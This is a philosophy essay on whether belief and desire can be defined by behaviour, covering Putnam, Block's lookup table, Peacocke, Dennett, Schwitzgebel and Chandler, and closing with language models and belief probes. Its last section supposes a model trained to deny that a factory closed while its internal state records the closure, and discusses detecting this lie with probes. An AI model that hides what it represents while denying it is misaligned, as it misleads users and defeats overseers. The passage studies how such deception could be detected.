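### Pain that never shows

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacks logical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about mental events is really talk about actual and possible behaviour. He imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, even in agony. They dislike pain as much as we do, and if asked, they admit to it in pleasant, even voices. After millions of years, their children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology, so even the babies don't cry. He then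 imagines "super-super-spartans", who won't admit to pain at all and pretend not to know the word.

If this story makes sense, then the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even what they would normally do. Putnam compares pain to polio. The disease causes its symptoms, and a cause is not a construction out of its effects. Once doctors had found the virus, they could discover that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio.

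We would wrongly conclude from a trace of the super-super-spartans' behaviour that they feel no pain. We could learn a little more from their policy, because it includes how they would respond if somebody argued them out of their ideology. Putnam describes a converted super-spartan who begins to groan like anyone else and reports that his pains are no worse than before. But if no argument or bribe would work on the super-super-spartans, their policy is the same as that of people who feel no pain, and we would have to examine their brains. Putnam thinks this could settle whether they feel pain. Scientists might learn to decode brain waves into English, check the code on ordinary people, and then read "This pain is intolerable" in the brain waves of somebody who is smiling.

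Pain, however, is neither a belief nor a desire, and the story relies on beliefs and desires to explain the silence. A super-super-spartan keeps quiet because he believes a scream would disgrace his family and he doesn't want that. It is harder to tell such a story about a desire. Suppose a chess player wants to lose but would never, in any position or for any reward, make a move or a remark that showed it. Dennett could reply that this player doesn't want to lose, which sounds far less absurd than telling someone in agony that he feels nothing. We could add that the player is secretly miserable whenever he wins, but then what seems undeniable is his misery, which is a feeling and not a desire.

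Critics have still accused Dennett of logical behaviourism, the doctrine that Putnam attacked. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) answers fourteen essays on his work, including one titled "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". The label fits only loosely, because Dennett attributes beliefs and desires in whole sets and so doesn't need each statement about a belief to translate into a statement about behaviour.

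### A conversation from a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would fake intelligence perfectly without having any. It is harder to see how this could happen than how an intelligent person could hide her intelligence. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. He wants to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He takes this definition from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

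Those last words make this a definition by policy, which rules out some simple tricks. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Some people liked it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A trace of her conversation might look fairly sensible, but anyone who set out to test the program would soon have exposed it.

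Block imagines a machine whose programmers write down every remark a judge could open with and one sensible reply to each, perhaps what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They do the same for everything the judge could say next, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine finds the judge's words in this branching table and types out the stored reply. It answers as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

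To estimate the table's size, Block arbitrarily supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of about twenty words. If the judge and machine exchange 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The branching table is smaller because it branches only on what the judge says. If the judge speaks *n* times, the table needs about 10¹⁵ⁿ replies.

| Remarks by the judge | Replies in the table | Comparison |
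|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

A lookup table that covered every conversation with four remarks by the judge would not fit in the Earth, even if each reply took up only one atom, and the true figures are probably much worse. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, using mostly the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that this allows 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. Fifty turns would need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ replies, which is more than the total he gives. The table also has to record how long to wait before each character, since the person it imitates should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

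Block isn't troubled by these numbers, because a definition of what intelligence is has to hold for any machine we can coherently describe, including ones nobody could build. Impossibility in practice does affect how good behaviour is as evidence. If something in our world can talk sensibly for an hour about anything we like, it can't be reading its replies from a complete table, so we can infer that it works in some other way, even though its behaviour and the way it works are different things.

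At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested adding to the definition a requirement that the system produce its sensible replies without exponential explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every extra turn. Block answered that this restricts what goes on inside the system, so accepting it means accepting his point that behaviour is not enough. He also thought the requirement was either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the table might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may only postpone it.

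Block is right that the repaired definition no longer mentions only behaviour. But a limit on size or effort is a modest addition, since it doesn't specify what parts a system must have, let alone require an internal goal structure. Block's further examples are meant to show that such a limit still wouldn't be enough. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to predict what your fingers will type. It can simulate a year with the same equipment as an hour, and Block doubts that it thinks. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the intuition is much weaker than the one about the table.

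McDermott also resists the intuition about the table. Suppose researchers write a program that models a human mind. Another program could then run it in advance on every possible series of remarks and store the results, so nobody has to think up the replies. The resulting table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original. But a calculator that looks up a stored sine gives the right answer without working it out. Block and his opponents disagree about whether believing is more like giving the answer or working it out.

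Block's argument concerns thought in general, but it also applies to belief and desire. Under any definition based on policy alone, the machine has the same beliefs and desires as an Aunt Bertha who would give the same replies. An incomplete table has a different policy from hers, though a trace may not show the difference, but a complete table has the same policy. We could object that a policy covers conversations of every length, while Block's machine runs out of replies after an hour. Block points out that people run out too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

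### Control from elsewhere

Block uses an example to show that good performance can mislead. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves onto the second board and the second grandmaster's replies onto the first. Someone who watches only one board will think Jones is a genius.

The remedy here is to widen the interface so that the moves on both boards count as inputs. Jones's policy is then to repeat on each board the move his opponent has just made on the other. We could confirm this by replacing one grandmaster with a beginner, since Jones would immediately start playing like a beginner on the other board.

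Christopher Peacocke described a more extreme case in *Sense and Content* (1983), which, unlike the super-spartans, concerns belief and desire directly. A human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer uses an enormous but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation. The body therefore behaves normally in every situation, but Peacocke holds that it is only a Martian marionette, with no beliefs or desires.

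In Peacocke's example, the computer's location on Mars seems to matter less than its use of a list. In his story "Where Am I?" (1978), Dennett imagines that surgeons move his brain to a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Most readers can easily suppose that he still has beliefs and desires. If Peacocke's computer worked as a brain does, we might say the same about it, so the example adds little to Block's machine except a body.

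Distance affects which system we should attribute the beliefs to. The radio signals are among the body's inputs, and the body obeys them whatever its eyes and ears receive. If we jam the radio, the body falls over. A definition based on policy can therefore agree with Peacocke that the body has no beliefs of its own. But the body and the computer together have a human policy, so the definition must attribute human beliefs to the pair, and Peacocke would reject that as well.

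### Which desire did she act on?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a woman, Alice, who wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and can do both at her office. Either desire would be enough to take her there. We can still say that this time she went only to see her assistant. For that to be true, it seems, the two desires must be separate things inside her, and only one of them caused her to go.

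The argument goes back to a 1963 challenge from Donald Davidson. Someone may have several good reasons for an action but act on only one, and Davidson asked what could connect that reason with the action if not causation. Jerry Fodor went further and required an explicit internal representation for each belief or desire that causes anything. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) explains that Fodor allows us to attribute other beliefs loosely, much as we call a muddy liquid "water", but denies that these attributions explain anything.

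A policy can leave out which reason Alice acted on. Suppose she goes to the office if she has e-mails to send, if her assistant is there, or both, and otherwise stays at home. One mechanism would check for e-mails first and, if there were any, have her leave at once. Another would check on the assistant first. On a day when both reasons hold, she goes because of the e-mails under the first mechanism and because of her assistant under the second. Yet both mechanisms give the same result for every combination of reasons, so asking what Alice would have done if her assistant had been ill can't distinguish them. If the interface records timing, we might notice that under the first mechanism she leaves sooner when her only reason is e-mail than when it is her assistant, but adding a suitable delay to the mechanism would remove that difference.

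We don't know that Alice's brain contains separate checks like these. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small neural network to judge whether sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. The network stored all sixteen in the same set of connections, so they thought it made no sense to ask which sentence's stored information had produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

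Dennett would avoid that conclusion by denying that beliefs have to be parts of anything. Stich reports that Dennett classes them as "abstracta", things we use in calculation and don't expect to find inside a system. His favourite comparison is with centres of gravity. We can say that a bus tipped over because its centre of gravity was too high, even though the centre of gravity isn't one of the bus's parts. Dennett also had a moral motive. If having a belief required a particular kind of brain state or program, scientists might discover that people don't share one, and we would have to conclude that nobody believes anything or acts responsibly. That is a good reason to want a definition of belief that doesn't depend on such discoveries, but it doesn't show that our ordinary notion of belief is independent of them.

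The comparison with centres of gravity also does not explain why Alice went. Dennett has to say that if nothing she would do or say could favour one reason over the other, there is no fact about which one she acted on. This is consistent with his view of rival interpretations. But in the example with two checks, there clearly is such a fact. It is a fact about the mechanism, so a policy alone cannot capture it.

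### Dispositions and experiments

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism also treats belief as a pattern. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he holds that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, the set of dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that the bakery is open is disposed to go there for bread, to say that it is open, to feel surprised at a locked door and to infer that she can still get a cake. Surprise and inference needn't show in behaviour, so on his account two people with the same policy could differ in what they believe.

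A dispositionalist can appeal to Alice's thoughts and feelings more easily than Dennett can. On this view, if on the way she was rehearsing what to tell her assistant, and would have felt that the journey was wasted had he been out, then she went in order to see him. This evidence doesn't require a separate internal object for each desire. It may not satisfy a defender of the causal objection, since someone can rehearse a conversation on a journey she is making for another reason.

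The account does well with people who only half believe something. Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed. Ben would tell anyone who asked that it is closed, but out of habit he keeps driving towards it. Schwitzgebel says that Ben is between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, and that once we have described his dispositions there is nothing further to find out.

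In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists have discovered regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On a view like theirs, Ben may store two conflicting representations and retrieve one when he talks and the other when he drives. A psychologist could then study what determines which one he retrieves.

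A 1990 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues is an example of this kind of regularity. People read invented definitions such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded just after the signal, and they had to press a button. People who had been interrupted in this way while learning about a statement were later more likely to remember it as true if it was false, but no more likely to remember it as false if it was true. Gilbert argues that we accept a statement as soon as we understand it and need a further step to reject it, so an interruption can leave us believing it.

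A dispositionalist could add this tendency to the list of things people are disposed to do, and a full policy already includes it, since the tone is an input and the button press is an output. But the list wouldn't explain why the errors run in only one direction, whereas a stored representation and a separate act of rejection would. That explanation is uncertain, because in 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found that the effect disappeared for statements that are informative when false. Even if Gilbert is right, his results give good reason to posit representations in people, but they don't show that a creature that worked differently would have no beliefs.

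### Tacit beliefs and desires

Some explanations seem to need a belief that the system doesn't represent anywhere. Fred Dretske's example is a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes. One internal state responds to the light and another to hunger. The rat presses because it believes that pressing will bring food, but no third state represents that belief. The belief is tacit and consists in how training has connected the two states.

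Chandler gives a general definition of tacit belief and desire based on biological function. Suppose an organism has a trait whose function is to bring about a certain outcome, and the trait works properly only in certain conditions. If nothing in the organism checks for those conditions, it tacitly believes that they hold. If nothing in it has the job of commanding the behaviour, it tacitly desires the outcome. Chandler's example is a fungus that catches roundworms. When a worm rubs against it, a small loop forms and strangles the worm. Something in the fungus responds to rubbing, but nothing in it stands for food, and according to Chandler it tacitly wants to eat the worm. He also attributes a tacit desire to the chess program that brought its queen out early, but only by supposing that its designers meant it to do so.

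Taken literally, the definition may fail for the fungus. Whatever responds to the rubbing also has the function of triggering the loop, so it could count as a command, which would make the desire explicit. Chandler evidently wants to distinguish states that detect something from states that direct behaviour, but in simple organisms a single state often does both.

Chandler can answer Davidson by appealing to function. The fungus might get food by strangling worms and also protect itself from them. If loops spread through the population because they brought in food, then the fungus wants food, and the protection is a side effect. The planets follow Kepler's laws but don't believe them, because their orbits have no function. Alice's case is harder, because a single trip to the office has no history of selection. We would have to appeal to something that does, such as a habit she acquired because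 it had worked in the past.

Chandler's account also uses history instead of behaviour to fix the content of beliefs and desires. On this account, a behaviour acquires its reasons only once selection has favoured it. The first fungus that strangled a worm therefore wanted nothing, while its distant descendants want food, even if their policy and internal chemistry are exactly the same. Defining belief and desire this way requires looking at an organism's ancestors as well as its inputs and outputs.

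Chandler also denies that beliefs are ever internal states or causes, even when the organism represents something. His example is an animal that sinks because its pouch is full of lead. The lead makes it sink, but isn't the tendency to sink. Similarly, an internal state may make it true that an animal believes something without being the belief. This treats tacit and explicit beliefs alike. But Davidson wanted to know what connects a reason with the action it explains, and for Alice's trip Chandler offers a history of selection instead of a cause on the day she made it.

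### Language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold the sort of conversation that Block imagined, but they aren't the machine he described. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, less than one bit for each of the 10¹⁵ opening remarks in his estimate. It must therefore produce most of its replies from something far more compact than a list, but that doesn't settle whether it believes any of them.

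In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist view. Like Dennett, they tie belief and desire to the best interpretation of a system, so ChatGPT could have both even though it is a neural network. An interpreter still has to say what ChatGPT wants. One familiar answer is to predict the next word, because that was its first training task. Another is to help the user, because developers then trained it to do so.

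To test whether a language model wants to help or wants to continue a text as its author would have, we could give it a document that contains the mistake "7 × 8 = 54" and ask it to carry on. A model that wanted to continue the text might repeat the mistake, and one that wanted to help would point it out. If the model usually points it out, the desire to help predicts its behaviour better. But we could predict the correction equally well by supposing that the model wants to predict the next word and believes it is reading a transcript in which a helpful assistant speaks next. The interpretationist has to prefer one of these explanations for its simplicity or for some other reason.

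David Chalmers separates the usefulness of such interpretations from their truth. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever else is true of it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Block could agree that his machine has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it thinks. The term lets people with different theories of belief describe a model in the same words. But it makes explicit the as-if reading of the intentional stance, so it has the same indeterminacy.

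Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and may play a tutor in one and a pirate in another. Quasi-beliefs attributed to the model as a whole will therefore conflict, while those attributed to whatever persists through a single conversation may be fairly consistent. This is again a choice about where to draw the interface. Once a conversation has begun, the model's policy for the rest of that conversation may differ greatly from its policy in another.

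Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein start from a model's internal activity. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) concerns probes, small programs that read this activity to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true. They propose four conditions for saying that a probe has found something like a belief. Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects the model knows about. Coherence requires the readings to be consistent, so that if "Paris is in France" comes out as very probable, its negation comes out as very improbable. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the detected state when producing its output.

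These conditions are hard to meet. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes that had seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, and found that they failed to generalise to simple negations. Such probes probably detect some other feature that correlates with truth in their training sentences. The condition of use answers the causal objection more directly, because researchers can test it by altering the state. It also weakens the argument from the network that stored sixteen sentences together, because information spread over many connections may still form a pattern that researchers can alter separately.

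The two approaches rely on different evidence. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny that a certain factory has closed, but a probe that meets all four conditions on other subjects indicates that the model takes the factory to be closed. An interpretationist would look at more of the model's policy, such as by asking it to plan a delivery route. If the route avoids the factory, both sides can say that the model believes the factory has closed and is lying about it.

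If no prompt would make the model act on the closure, it resembles a super-super-spartan. An interpretationist who looks only at the model's policy has no more reason to say that it knows the factory has closed than to say that it has been misinformed. But the hidden state may help to produce the denial, as a liar keeps track of the truth to avoid it. Researchers could test this by altering the state and checking whether the denials stop, and no conversation with the model could replace that test.
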